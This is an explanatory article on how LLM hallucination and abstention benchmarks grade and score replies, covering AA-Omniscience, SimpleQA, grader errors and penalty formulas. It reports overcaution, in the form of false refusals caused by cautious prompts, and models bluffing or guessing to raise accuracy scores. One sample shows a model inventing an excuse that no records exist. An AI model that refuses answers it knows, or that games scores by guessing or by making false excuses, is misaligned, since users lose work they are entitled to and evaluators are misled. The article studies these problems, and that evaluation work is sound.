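Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks it second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's accuracy should therefore be at least the 66% that Opus 5.5 reached at its best setting. The hallucination rate applies only to the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, which are at most about a third of the test, so Astra gave wrong answers to no more than about 20% of all questions. The 59% also doesn't show that OpenAI's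 newer model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra's 51% comes from the old version of the test.

Fable 5.1 is the predecessor of Fable 5.2, which led on accuracy in November. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with a "fallback", another model that takes over when safeguards block a request, so a few of the answers may not have come from Fable.

The accuracy scores in the table may not show which model has stored more knowledge. Fable 5.1 beat Gemini 4 Carbon by about 9 points, but Carbon gave neither a full answer nor a wrong one on 37% of the questions. If Carbon could answer a quarter of those correctly when required to answer, the lead would disappear, though this doesn't count any answers that Fable 5.1 held back. A quarter is not obviously too high, given how many correct answers the models in *R-Tuning* lost after they were trained to decline.

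### Is Gemini 4 Carbon's rate 11% or 4.2%?

Reports of Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate conflict. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports 4.2% and attributes the figure to AA-Omniscience v1.1 as updated on November 7. Artificial Analysis reports 11% for Carbon at high effort, also on v1.1, so a difference in benchmark version doesn't explain the gap.

The 4.2% figure is more likely to come from a mix-up of two Gemini models than from a different effort setting, though Voss doesn't name the setting. Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate on its page. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Argon could also fit that description, since its accuracy can be as high as 49%. Until someone shows otherwise, 11% at high effort is the figure to use for Carbon.

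The difference affects the implied accuracy and share of non-answers as well as the ranking. With an overall score of 54, a rate of 4.2% would imply about 56% accuracy instead of 59%, and non-answers or partial answers to about 42% of questions instead of 37%.

### The same model with a more cautious prompt

AA-Omniscience gives every model the same instruction, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. But the instruction may affect some models more than others, and testing only one wording can't show how much. A model that declines 10% of questions when told to answer only if confident might decline 9% or 2% without that instruction.

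Testers also disagree about what to ask models for. HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis runs alongside AA-Omniscience, has 1,000 very hard questions, 500 of them about knowledge. Its standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. An unsure model can therefore answer with a low confidence score, whereas in AA-Omniscience it can express doubt only by declining.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, isolated the effect of wording by giving each model the same SimpleQA questions under four different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The mildest prompt told the model to answer if it was confident, and the most cautious told it to prefer leaving a question unanswered.

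Across five open models, the refusal rate changed by an average of +0.98 and overall correct by −0.80 between the run with the fewest refusals and the run with the most. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The base seems to be something like each model's average across runs, because one model's overall correct changed by −1.31, and a rate can't fall by more than 100% of its starting value. If the base is the average of the two runs, a change of −0.80 would take a model from, for example, 14% correct to 6%.

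The models differed widely. For Mistral-123B, refusals changed by +0.93 and correct answers by −0.40. For Qwen2.5-72B, the changes were +0.43 and −0.84. These are relative changes, so they depend on each model's starting rates. A model that already refuses often will show a small relative rise even if it adds many new refusals, and a model with few correct answers will show a large relative fall if it loses some of them. Qwen's figures therefore don't necessarily mean that it was worse at selecting which questions to decline.

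Overall correct fell in all five models. Their weights were the same in every run, so they hadn't lost any stored facts. Apart from some random variation in the replies, the missing correct answers were false refusals caused by the cautious prompt. Correct given attempted rose for all five models, by 0.49 on average, because the prompt removed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, though it removed many of both.

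Pan and colleagues point out that a developer can use a prompt to raise a model's refusal rate without making the model any better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

### An instruction to use only the supplied facts

Some prompts that weren't written to test caution still produce non-answers. Developers of retrieval-augmented systems often tell the model to answer only from the retrieved documents or database entries. A closed-book test provides none, so a model that follows this instruction has to decline even if it has stored the answer.

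In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) measured how the prompt affects how often models decline, using 125 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The study tested six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one condition, the prompt supplied no facts, only a note that none were available. A strict instruction told the models to use only the provided facts, and a permissive one let them add their own knowledge.

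Canedo scored the replies with F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With no facts supplied, the models averaged 0.299 under the permissive instruction and 0.035 under the strict one, a drop of about 88%. A reworded version of the strict instruction scored 0.019, so the drop doesn't depend on one particular wording.

F1 doesn't count non-answers directly, and the two prompts also differed in layout. The strict prompt required a fixed layout, an answer followed by its supporting facts, while the permissive one allowed free text. Canedo found that the scoring method was sensitive to layout. When the models had the correct facts, changing the scoring method reversed which prompt scored higher. But layout can't explain most of the drop to 0.035, because the strict prompt scored 0.579 with the same layout when the correct facts were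 supplied.

The models also followed the strict instruction when the supplied facts were useless. When Canedo gave them facts about an unrelated subject, they scored 0.005 with the strict prompt. With the permissive prompt they scored 0.231, not far below the 0.299 they scored with that prompt and no facts, so they could still use much of what they had stored.

This difference misled Canedo in an early version of the study, which used the strict instruction when it supplied facts and the permissive one when it didn't. Supplying facts appeared to make the models worse on questions that needed three or four steps of reasoning, but only the models without facts had been free to use their stored knowledge. Canedo retracted the finding. With the strict instruction in both conditions, supplying facts helped on questions of one, two and three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

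## How a grader decides that a reply is a non-answer

Every rate in the last section comes from labels on individual replies. Reading thousands of replies per model by hand would take too long, so testers use a grader, which is either a fixed rule for comparing text or a language model with written instructions.

One of Wei and colleagues' example questions asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The table shows how five graders would classify six replies if each grader followed its rules exactly. The first two replies come from Wei and colleagues, and the other four are hypothetical.

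| Reply | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | Contains the answer | Phrase list, then "contains" | SimpleQA's model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | correct | 1.00 | correct | correct | correct |
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | wrong | 0.33 | correct | correct | correct |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was Wout Weghorst" | wrong | 0.33 | correct | non-answer | correct |
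| "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst" | wrong | 0.44 | correct | correct | incorrect |
| "I'm sorry, but I don't know" | wrong | 0 | wrong | non-answer | not attempted |
| "I'm sorry, I don't know for certain, but I'd guess Virgil van Dijk" | wrong | 0 | wrong | non-answer | incorrect |

### Comparing words

Exact match counts a reply as correct only if it has the same words as the reference answer. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering tests, notes that even a small deviation scores 0. This works for a base model that completes a sentence with a bare name, but it marks a chat model wrong for putting the same name in a full sentence.

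Testers often list several accepted wordings for each answer, but a list can miss some. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a reply can fail exact match because the list lacks a valid answer, so the failure doesn't prove that the model invented something. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers judged models' answers by hand and found that exact match severely underestimated accuracy. Most of the failures came from differences in wording.

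String comparison can also change how systems rank. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared it with human grading for five systems. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, one system came last with 50.7% under string comparison but third with 70.3% under human grading, and the top two systems swapped places. On TriviaQA the order stayed the same, and no score changed by more than 5 points.

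Word overlap gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the reply's words that match the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full sentence about Weghorst has ten words, two of which match, so its precision is 0.2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst" leaves the question open but scores 0.44, higher than the correct sentence, because it has only seven words.

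Neither method has a label for non-answers. Both give an apology the same zero as a wrong guess, so a tester who sees only the scores can't tell a model that declines to answer from one that invents answers.

### Searching for the answer inside the reply

A simple repair is to count a reply as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. This correctly accepts the full sentence and the hedged name, but it also accepts "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst", "It wasn't Wout Weghorst" and a list of the whole Dutch squad. The rule favours models that write long replies, because each extra name is another chance to match. It still counts an apology as a wrong answer.

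### Searching for apologies

Some testers separate non-answers from errors by searching for stock phrases. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used such a rule alongside language-model graders. The rule counts a reply as a non-answer if its first sentence contains one of ten phrases, such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unable to answer". Otherwise, it checks whether the reply contains the correct answer.

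This rule catches the plain apology in the table, but it labels the hedged correct answer and the wrong guess as non-answers too. It also misses "I apologize, but I could not find that", which contains none of the ten phrases and so counts as wrong.

A longer list would catch that reply but also make more false matches. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) used a list that included "I apologize", "I cannot" and "as an AI" on replies to yes/no questions. Simple matching wrongly flagged many replies that objected to the request and then answered it, so the paper switched to searching for a yes or no first, and for refusal phrases only afterwards. This works less well for open questions, because a tester can search for the right name but can't list every possible wrong one. The hedged Weghorst reply would count as an answer, but the van Dijk guess would still count as a non-answer.

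Moon measured how much the choice of grader matters, using replies from twelve versions of small open models. Moon prompted the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, then labelled a sample of replies by hand without seeing which model had written them, compared these labels with a second set from Claude, and settled the differences. On 240 random replies, a language model with SimpleQA-style instructions matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, and the phrase rule 83.8%. On another 60 replies, chosen because these two graders disagreed, the language model matched the final labels 86.7% of the time, and the phrase rule 10.0%.

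The phrase rule did badly partly because many non-answers contain no phrase like "I don't know". The model grader classified about 20% of replies as non-answers, but more than a third of these had no listed phrase in the first sentence. Some had reached the length limit before giving an answer. In three of the four model families, nearly all the non-answers lacked such a phrase, so the phrase rule found almost none.

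The two graders disagreed about whether a reply was a non-answer in just 0.4% of cases once Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Phrase matching can therefore work well when the tester dictates the phrase, but this instruction also made the models abstain far more often.

### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, along with worked examples and instructions that define its three grades:

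- **Correct:** the reply fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges the contradiction.
- **Not attempted:** the reply doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

Hedging doesn't change the grade, so the hedged Weghorst reply in the table is graded correct and the apologetic guess of van Dijk is graded incorrect. If hedged guesses counted as non-answers, a model could avoid every error by putting "I think" before its guesses.

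Numerical answers are easier to hedge than others. In one of the grader's examples, the correct answer is that a paper has 120,000 citations. The grader marks the reply "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, because the second reply neither confirms nor contradicts the correct figure.

The third definition, "not attempted", is broader than a refusal because it covers any reply that lacks the answer and doesn't contradict it, which could include a reply about something else. The worked examples don't follow the definitions exactly. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, although it contradicts nothing. A reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted.

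Other testers define a non-answer differently. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) must ignore hedging words and count even a random guess as an attempt, so it would probably count "around 100k" as one.

### How often model graders make mistakes

Wei and colleagues read 100 correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not-attempted replies and disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300, though they say this was not a formal study. They also found 15 grader errors in a review of human answers, but they reviewed only answers the grader had marked wrong, so they could not tell how often it accepted wrong ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites evidence that model graders sometimes accept long incorrect replies, even in mathematics.

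*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a similarly low error rate. Its grader agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of replies to questions with a single answer.

Graders do worse in some other settings. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its grader agreed with a human 84% of the time on whether a reply was a non-answer. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader labeled the reply a non-answer and the human didn't. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a detector that combined keywords with a model grader, and this detector also agreed with people on 84 of 100 replies. It flagged 43 replies as non-answers, while a majority of the human raters flagged 33. Most of the excess came from hedging, in replies that discussed at length how little information there was but ended with a definite answer.

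*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, found the same bias at a much lower rate. Its grader differed from the human majority on 4 of 200 responses, each time labeling a response an abstention when the majority did not.

A grader can also miss non-answers. One of the graders tested in *AbstentionBench* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B, missed a quarter of the non-answers that people had identified. Because graders can err in either direction, a tester can't apply a standard correction and has to compare the grader with human labels on replies like the ones being tested.

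### Later changes to the instructions

For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues looked for replies that the original grader graded inconsistently. They had it grade each reply ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random, and read the replies whose grades varied most. In one example, the correct answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars per hour by 1913, and a model replied 180. The original instructions required numbers to be correct "to the last significant figure", but 200 can have one significant figure or three. The reply is correct if 200 has one, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if it has three.

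Reference answers in the revised benchmark include an acceptable range instead. For small counts, the range is usually just the exact number. For medium-sized quantities it is about 1% either way, and for very large ones about 5%. One question asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer was 8,282, and the old grader marked a model's answer of 8,333 wrong. The new range runs from 8,199 to 8,365, so that answer now counts as correct. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

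The new instructions also require a reply that mentions several candidates to commit to one. The grader then judges that answer, or marks the reply as not attempted if it doesn't commit. "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst" therefore moves from incorrect to not attempted, which makes sense because it doesn't settle on either player. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" stays incorrect because it means that both scored. The instructions also add "I cannot find any information" as an example of a non-answer.

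Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions about Korean culture, found that the original grader still put too many replies under "not attempted". They added examples of three kinds of reply that should count as incorrect:

- **An invented excuse.** Asked for the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award (the soprano Sumi Jo), a model said that the lack of clear records made it hard to give a name.
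- **An irrelevant answer.** Asked for a painter's courtesy name, a model named the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name.
- **Gibberish.** Asked what the pianist Seong-jin Cho played to win the Chopin competition, a model produced broken text in mixed languages.

On replies from one Korean reasoning model, HCX SEED 14B Think, the change raised the grader's agreement with human experts on whether a reply was "not attempted" or "incorrect" from 75.27% to 97.58%. This large improvement shows that the grader can apply the stricter boundary to this model's replies, but not that everyone should draw the boundary there.

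How to grade a reply that invents an excuse is debatable. Ko and colleagues are right to penalise a false claim about the records if the aim is to reward honesty. But the model may still have the name in its weights, so "not attempted" is the more useful label for measuring stored knowledge. Haas and colleagues treat such replies as non-answers, including the claim that *Severance* never states how long Burt worked in his department. Attempt rates on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

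In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the three grades for their closed-book test and added a fourth, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the reply matches the reference answer. A reply of "I don't know" is still graded "not attempted". They report that the extra label makes the grader more accurate. Because their main score counts only correct replies, an "unknown" lowers a model's score as much as an error does.

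The FACTS developers have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each reply three times and average the results, so that one unusual grade matters less. To check for bias towards Google's own models, they also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Which way each mistake moves the score

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 20. The table shows what happens if the grader mislabels ten replies in different ways.

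| Grader's mistake | Attempt rate | Overall correct | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 wrong answers labelled "not attempted" | 70% | 40% | 57% |
| 10 correct answers labelled "not attempted" | 70% | 30% | 43% |
| 10 non-answers labelled "incorrect" | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| 10 wrong answers labelled "correct" | 80% | 50% | 63% |

When the grader labels made-up answers as "not attempted", the model looks more cautious and reliable than it is. If the grader gives correct but hedged answers that label, the score leaves out knowledge that the model stated. Both mistakes lower the attempt rate by the same amount, so you can't tell from that rate alone which one occurred. Labelling non-answers as incorrect makes a cautious model look like one that guesses.

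A grader that reacts to hedging will mislabel more replies from a model that hedges often, which can distort comparisons between models. In Moon's study, the choice of grader reversed a finding. With the model grader, the tested models appeared on average about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the required threshold than when it was below. With the phrase rule, they appeared about 3 points less likely.

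## How scoring rules treat a non-answer

Once a grader has labelled every reply, a formula turns the labels into a score. Let *c* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, *i* the share it answers wrongly and *r* the share it declines, so that *c* + *i* + *r* = 1. Each formula gives *r* a weight, which determines whether a model gains or loses by guessing.

### The formulas in use

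Overall correct is *c*, so an error and an "I don't know" count the same. Correct given attempted leaves out the declined questions, so it equals *c*/(1 − *r*) and doesn't reflect how few questions the model may have answered.

Wei and colleagues combine the two into a single F-score, the harmonic mean, which simplifies to 2*c*/(2 − *r*). A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right 80% of the time when it answers gets the same F-score with only 19% of all questions right.

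Wei and colleagues also suggest a more direct score, *c* − *p* × *i*. A correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −*p*. (This penalty *p* plays the same role as λ in the training formula for reinforcement learning.)

The Omniscience Index, the headline score of AA-Omniscience, sets *p* to 1 and multiplies the result by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues give partially correct answers 0 points, the same as non-answers.

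These formulas can give very different results for the hypothetical models A and B, which had stored the same 40 answers. A got 40 questions right and 60 wrong, while B got 30 right and 20 wrong and declined 50. Both have an F-score of 40%, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, A scores −20 and B scores +10. The F-scores match only by coincidence, since B's would have been 50% if it had also answered the 10 declined questions whose answers it had stored.

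### When a guess pays

Suppose a model is about to decline a question, and its best guess has a chance *q* of being right. Under the "overall correct" metric, guessing instead raises the expected score whenever *q* is above zero, because a wrong guess scores the same as a non-answer.

For the next two scores, let *T* be the number of questions in the test, *A* the number the model has attempted and *C* the number it got right. Correct given attempted is *C*/*A*. One more guess changes it to (*C* + *q*)/(*A* + 1) on average, which is higher only if *q* is greater than *C*/*A*. A model could therefore get 100% by correctly answering the one question it is surest of and declining the rest.

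The F-score is 2*C*/(*T* + *A*). After one more guess its expected value is (2*C* + 2*q*)/(*T* + *A* + 1), which is higher than before if

*q* > *C*/(*T* + *A*) = F/2

By the formula above, a guess raises a model's F-score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. Wei and colleagues, crediting their OpenAI colleague Adam Kalai, describe a milder version of this flaw, in which guessing always helps if the chance of being right is better than even. Much less likely guesses also help, especially for weak models. A model with an F-score of 8% gains by answering any question on which it has more than a 4% chance of being right.

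With a fixed penalty *p* for a wrong answer, as in the earlier reinforcement learning calculation, guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right, *q*, is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. It is the same for every model, regardless of how well the model has done so far. Wei and colleagues say that this closes the loophole, although the tester has to choose a somewhat arbitrary *p*.

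| Score | Formula | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above | Result of declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correct | *c* | 0 | 0 |
| Correct given attempted | *c*/(1 − *r*) | the model's current score | undefined |
| F-score | 2*c*/(2 − *r*) | half the model's current F-score | 0 |
| Penalised score | *c* − *p* × *i* | *p*/(1 + *p*) | 0 |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (*c* − *i*) | 1/2, if no answer is partially correct | 0 |
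| Correct or declined (the *aiXamine* rule) | *c* + *r* | a guess never pays | 100% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | *i*/(1 − *c*) | a guess never pays | 0%, the best possible |

Under the measure in the last row, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly. A model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 non-answers has a rate of 20/60, or 33.3%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 20/59, or 33.9%. The rate is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy.

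Penalizing wrong answers by *p* points has the same effect on rankings as giving partial credit for non-answers. Adding *p* to the points for every reply and dividing by 1 + *p* doesn't change the order of the models. A correct answer is then still worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and a non-answer is worth *p*/(1 + *p*). The Omniscience Index therefore in effect gives half a point for "I don't know", a penalty of 9 gives nine tenths of a point, overall correct gives nothing, and the *aiXamine* rule gives a full point.

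### SimpleQA's 2024 results under different scores

The models OpenAI tested for the 2024 SimpleQA paper are long out of date, but Wei and colleagues published all three shares for each, so anyone can recalculate the scores. The two columns on the right apply penalties of 1 and 9.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct given attempted | F-score | *p* = 1 | *p* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
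| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 29.3 | −13.4 | −309 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 | −806 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 | −55.3 | −563 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168 |
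| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −171 |

(The paper prints 38.0 for GPT-4o's correct given attempted, but 38.2/99.0 is 38.6. The F-score of 38.4 also fits 38.6, since a harmonic mean has to lie between its two parts.)

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on overall correct and, by a smaller margin, on the F-score, but lower on correct given attempted. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o attempted 34 more than Sonnet and gave 9.3 more right answers and 24.7 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a non-answer earns zero, the two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.38 points (9.3 ÷ 24.7), and Sonnet scores higher when the penalty is larger.

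Sonnet could also have raised its F-score by guessing. Guesses raise the score if the share that are right is more than half the current F-score, which for Sonnet means more than 17.5%. If it had answered the 35 questions in every 100 that it declined, it would have needed only seven right answers to raise its score, even with 28 new errors.

With a penalty of 1, Claude 3 Haiku outscores GPT-4o, although it got only 5.1% of the questions right. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet scores highest of the eight models, although it got only 5.7% right, and o1-preview, the most accurate, comes fifth. These scores show which models made the fewest penalized mistakes, so they are not a sound ranking of what the models had stored.

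With a penalty of 1, all eight models have negative scores, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them all. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their index has the same problem. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 models they tested, though they say no real model came close to never answering. The best score on the revised test in October 2026 was 54, so declining every question is now much less competitive.

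A score of 0 for silence can be reasonable. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a user is better off with no answers than with GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA. But it is absurd to use the same score to decide which model knows more.

### Counting a non-answer as a failure

Many testers count a non-answer as wrong. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. They marked refusals, unreadable output and failed calls to the model as incorrect. They argue that every model should be scored on the same questions, that no model should be able to raise its apparent accuracy by skipping hard ones, and that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not the ability to choose which questions to skip.

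Counting a non-answer as wrong makes sense when the purpose is to find out what a user or an examiner gets by default. A candidate who leaves a question blank has not shown that they can answer it. The rule also prevents a model from raising its score by answering only the questions it is surest of, which the "correct given attempted" metric allows.

But the rule can count a plainly correct reply as wrong. Xun and colleagues also reran the picture questions without the pictures. In a small fraction of cases, the GPT-5 models replied that the picture was missing and gave no answer, and the main results count these replies as wrong. Xun and colleagues concluded from a separate check, in which the models had to guess, that the refusals reflected real uncertainty.

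Lucky guesses make the comparison even less fair. With five options, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, so a model that declines 100 such questions misses about 20 correct answers that a guesser would get without knowing any medicine.

A tester can reduce the distortion by reporting non-answers separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. It uses one code for replies stating that something needed to answer, such as an image, is missing, and another for cases where a technical error or content filter left no reply. Both score 0, but the results show how often each occurred, so readers who disagree with the zero can recalculate the score, as they can with the SimpleQA table.

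### Giving credit for declining

The opposing view is that a model is right to decline a question it would get wrong, and that accuracy scores penalize it for doing so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes the best-known case for this view. It compares models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing.

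The argument rests mainly on the first row of the formula table, where a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Under this rule, declining is never the best choice, whatever probability the model assigns to its answer. A model that guesses when unsure will score higher on every test graded this way than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty and never invents anything.

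Kalai and colleagues then checked how common such grading is in ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could rate below a fair reply with invented details. Most of the benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics, programming or following instructions rather than factual recall, which fits an argument about the scores that developers care about most. Kalai and colleagues think that publishing more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

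The mathematics is sound, but the causal claim is harder to establish. Developers decide how to train their models, and they can accept a lower benchmark score, as Phi-4's developers did. Anthropic competes on the same leaderboards as other companies, yet some of its Claude models declined up to 70% of questions in OpenAI's tests. The incentive to guess is real, but developers evidently differ in how far they follow it. OpenAI's own summary, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

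Giving credit for non-answers makes most sense when someone else can deal with the declined questions. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and which vaccines it funds. The answer form included an explicit option to decline. Epstein never counts a decline as correct, but treats the share of wrong answers as the main safety measure. This is because a clinic can pass a declined question to a person, but gets no warning when a model is confidently wrong.

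Two models with almost the same accuracy show why this matters. Without access to the rules, Mistral Small answered 53.3% of the questions correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 54.7%. Mistral Small never declined, so it got the other 46.7% wrong. Haiku declined 20.4% and got 24.8% wrong. Overall correct makes these models look interchangeable, but a clinic with a doctor on hand should clearly prefer Haiku. (Epstein ran Haiku through a different service from Mistral, with a prompt that may have included extra instructions, so some of its caution may not belong to the model.)

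The choice is harder when the cautious model also gets fewer questions right. Kimi K2.6 declined 14.7% of the questions. It gave 6.4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but also 7.5 fewer right ones. Kimi is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That seems likely for a question about a rule that decides whether a patient gets a subsidised medicine, and much less likely for a pub quiz question.

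### Treating a non-answer as missing data

In a test of stored knowledge, a non-answer is missing data, because the tester has not observed whether the model could have answered. Scoring it as 0 assumes the model does not know the answer, and giving it half a point does not reflect what the model knows.

The usual scores rely on assumptions about declined questions, and testers rarely state them. Treating overall correct as a measure of knowledge means assuming that the model would have got every declined question wrong, while treating correct given attempted that way means assuming that it would have done as well on those questions as on the others. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because models tend to decline questions they find harder but also make false refusals.

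Without an assumption about the declined questions, the SimpleQA figures give only a range for each model. If GPT-4o had also answered the questions it declined, it would have scored between 38.2% and 39.2%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range is 28.9% to 63.9%. To match GPT-4o's 38.2%, Sonnet would have needed to get about 27% of its declined questions right, compared with 44.5% of those it attempted. That is quite possible, so the table doesn't show which model had stored more of the answers.

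The ranges are still useful for larger differences. To match GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku would have needed to get 44% of its declined questions right, more than twice its rate on the questions it answered, so it almost certainly had stored fewer of the answers than GPT-4o. Narrowing the range requires new data, which Pan and colleagues collect by asking the declined questions again with a prompt that forces an answer.

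Failed calls are missing data too, and testers disagree about them in the same way. Xun and colleagues count them as wrong. Epstein leaves them out of the score, and dropped one model altogether because 67 of its 284 replies were empty, so the remaining questions might not have been representative.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In the SimpleQA table, cautious models score higher under some penalties and bold models under others. If the tester doesn't state the penalty, a model's result depends partly on whether its developer guessed the right level of caution. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* and adds an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

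If a wrong answer carries a penalty of *p*, a guess is worthwhile when its chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*). Setting this equal to a chosen threshold *t* gives *p* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% therefore requires a penalty of 1, and 90% requires 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above about 67%. A threshold of 0 is ordinary grading, with an instruction to make a best guess.

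Some exams for people already work this way. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT did in earlier years, and their instructions told candidates about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that a stated rule is fair even if the threshold is arbitrary, and that a single model could then perform best at every threshold by adapting its answers to each. They want to add stated thresholds to established benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating new specialised ones.

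They admit that existing models may not adapt in this way. A tester can check by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of its answers right.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In November 2026, Moon ran this check on open models. The main set had twelve models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from each of four families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each family, Moon tested one version after fine-tuning on examples, one after preference training and the released one. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers subjects from famous to obscure.

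Moon stated the rule in its equivalent form, with a non-answer worth *t*, a correct answer worth 1 and a wrong answer worth 0. On 500 of the questions, Moon varied the threshold and whether the prompt ended with an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". Varying both separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of reminding the model that it may decline.

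| Average share of questions declined | No threshold | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

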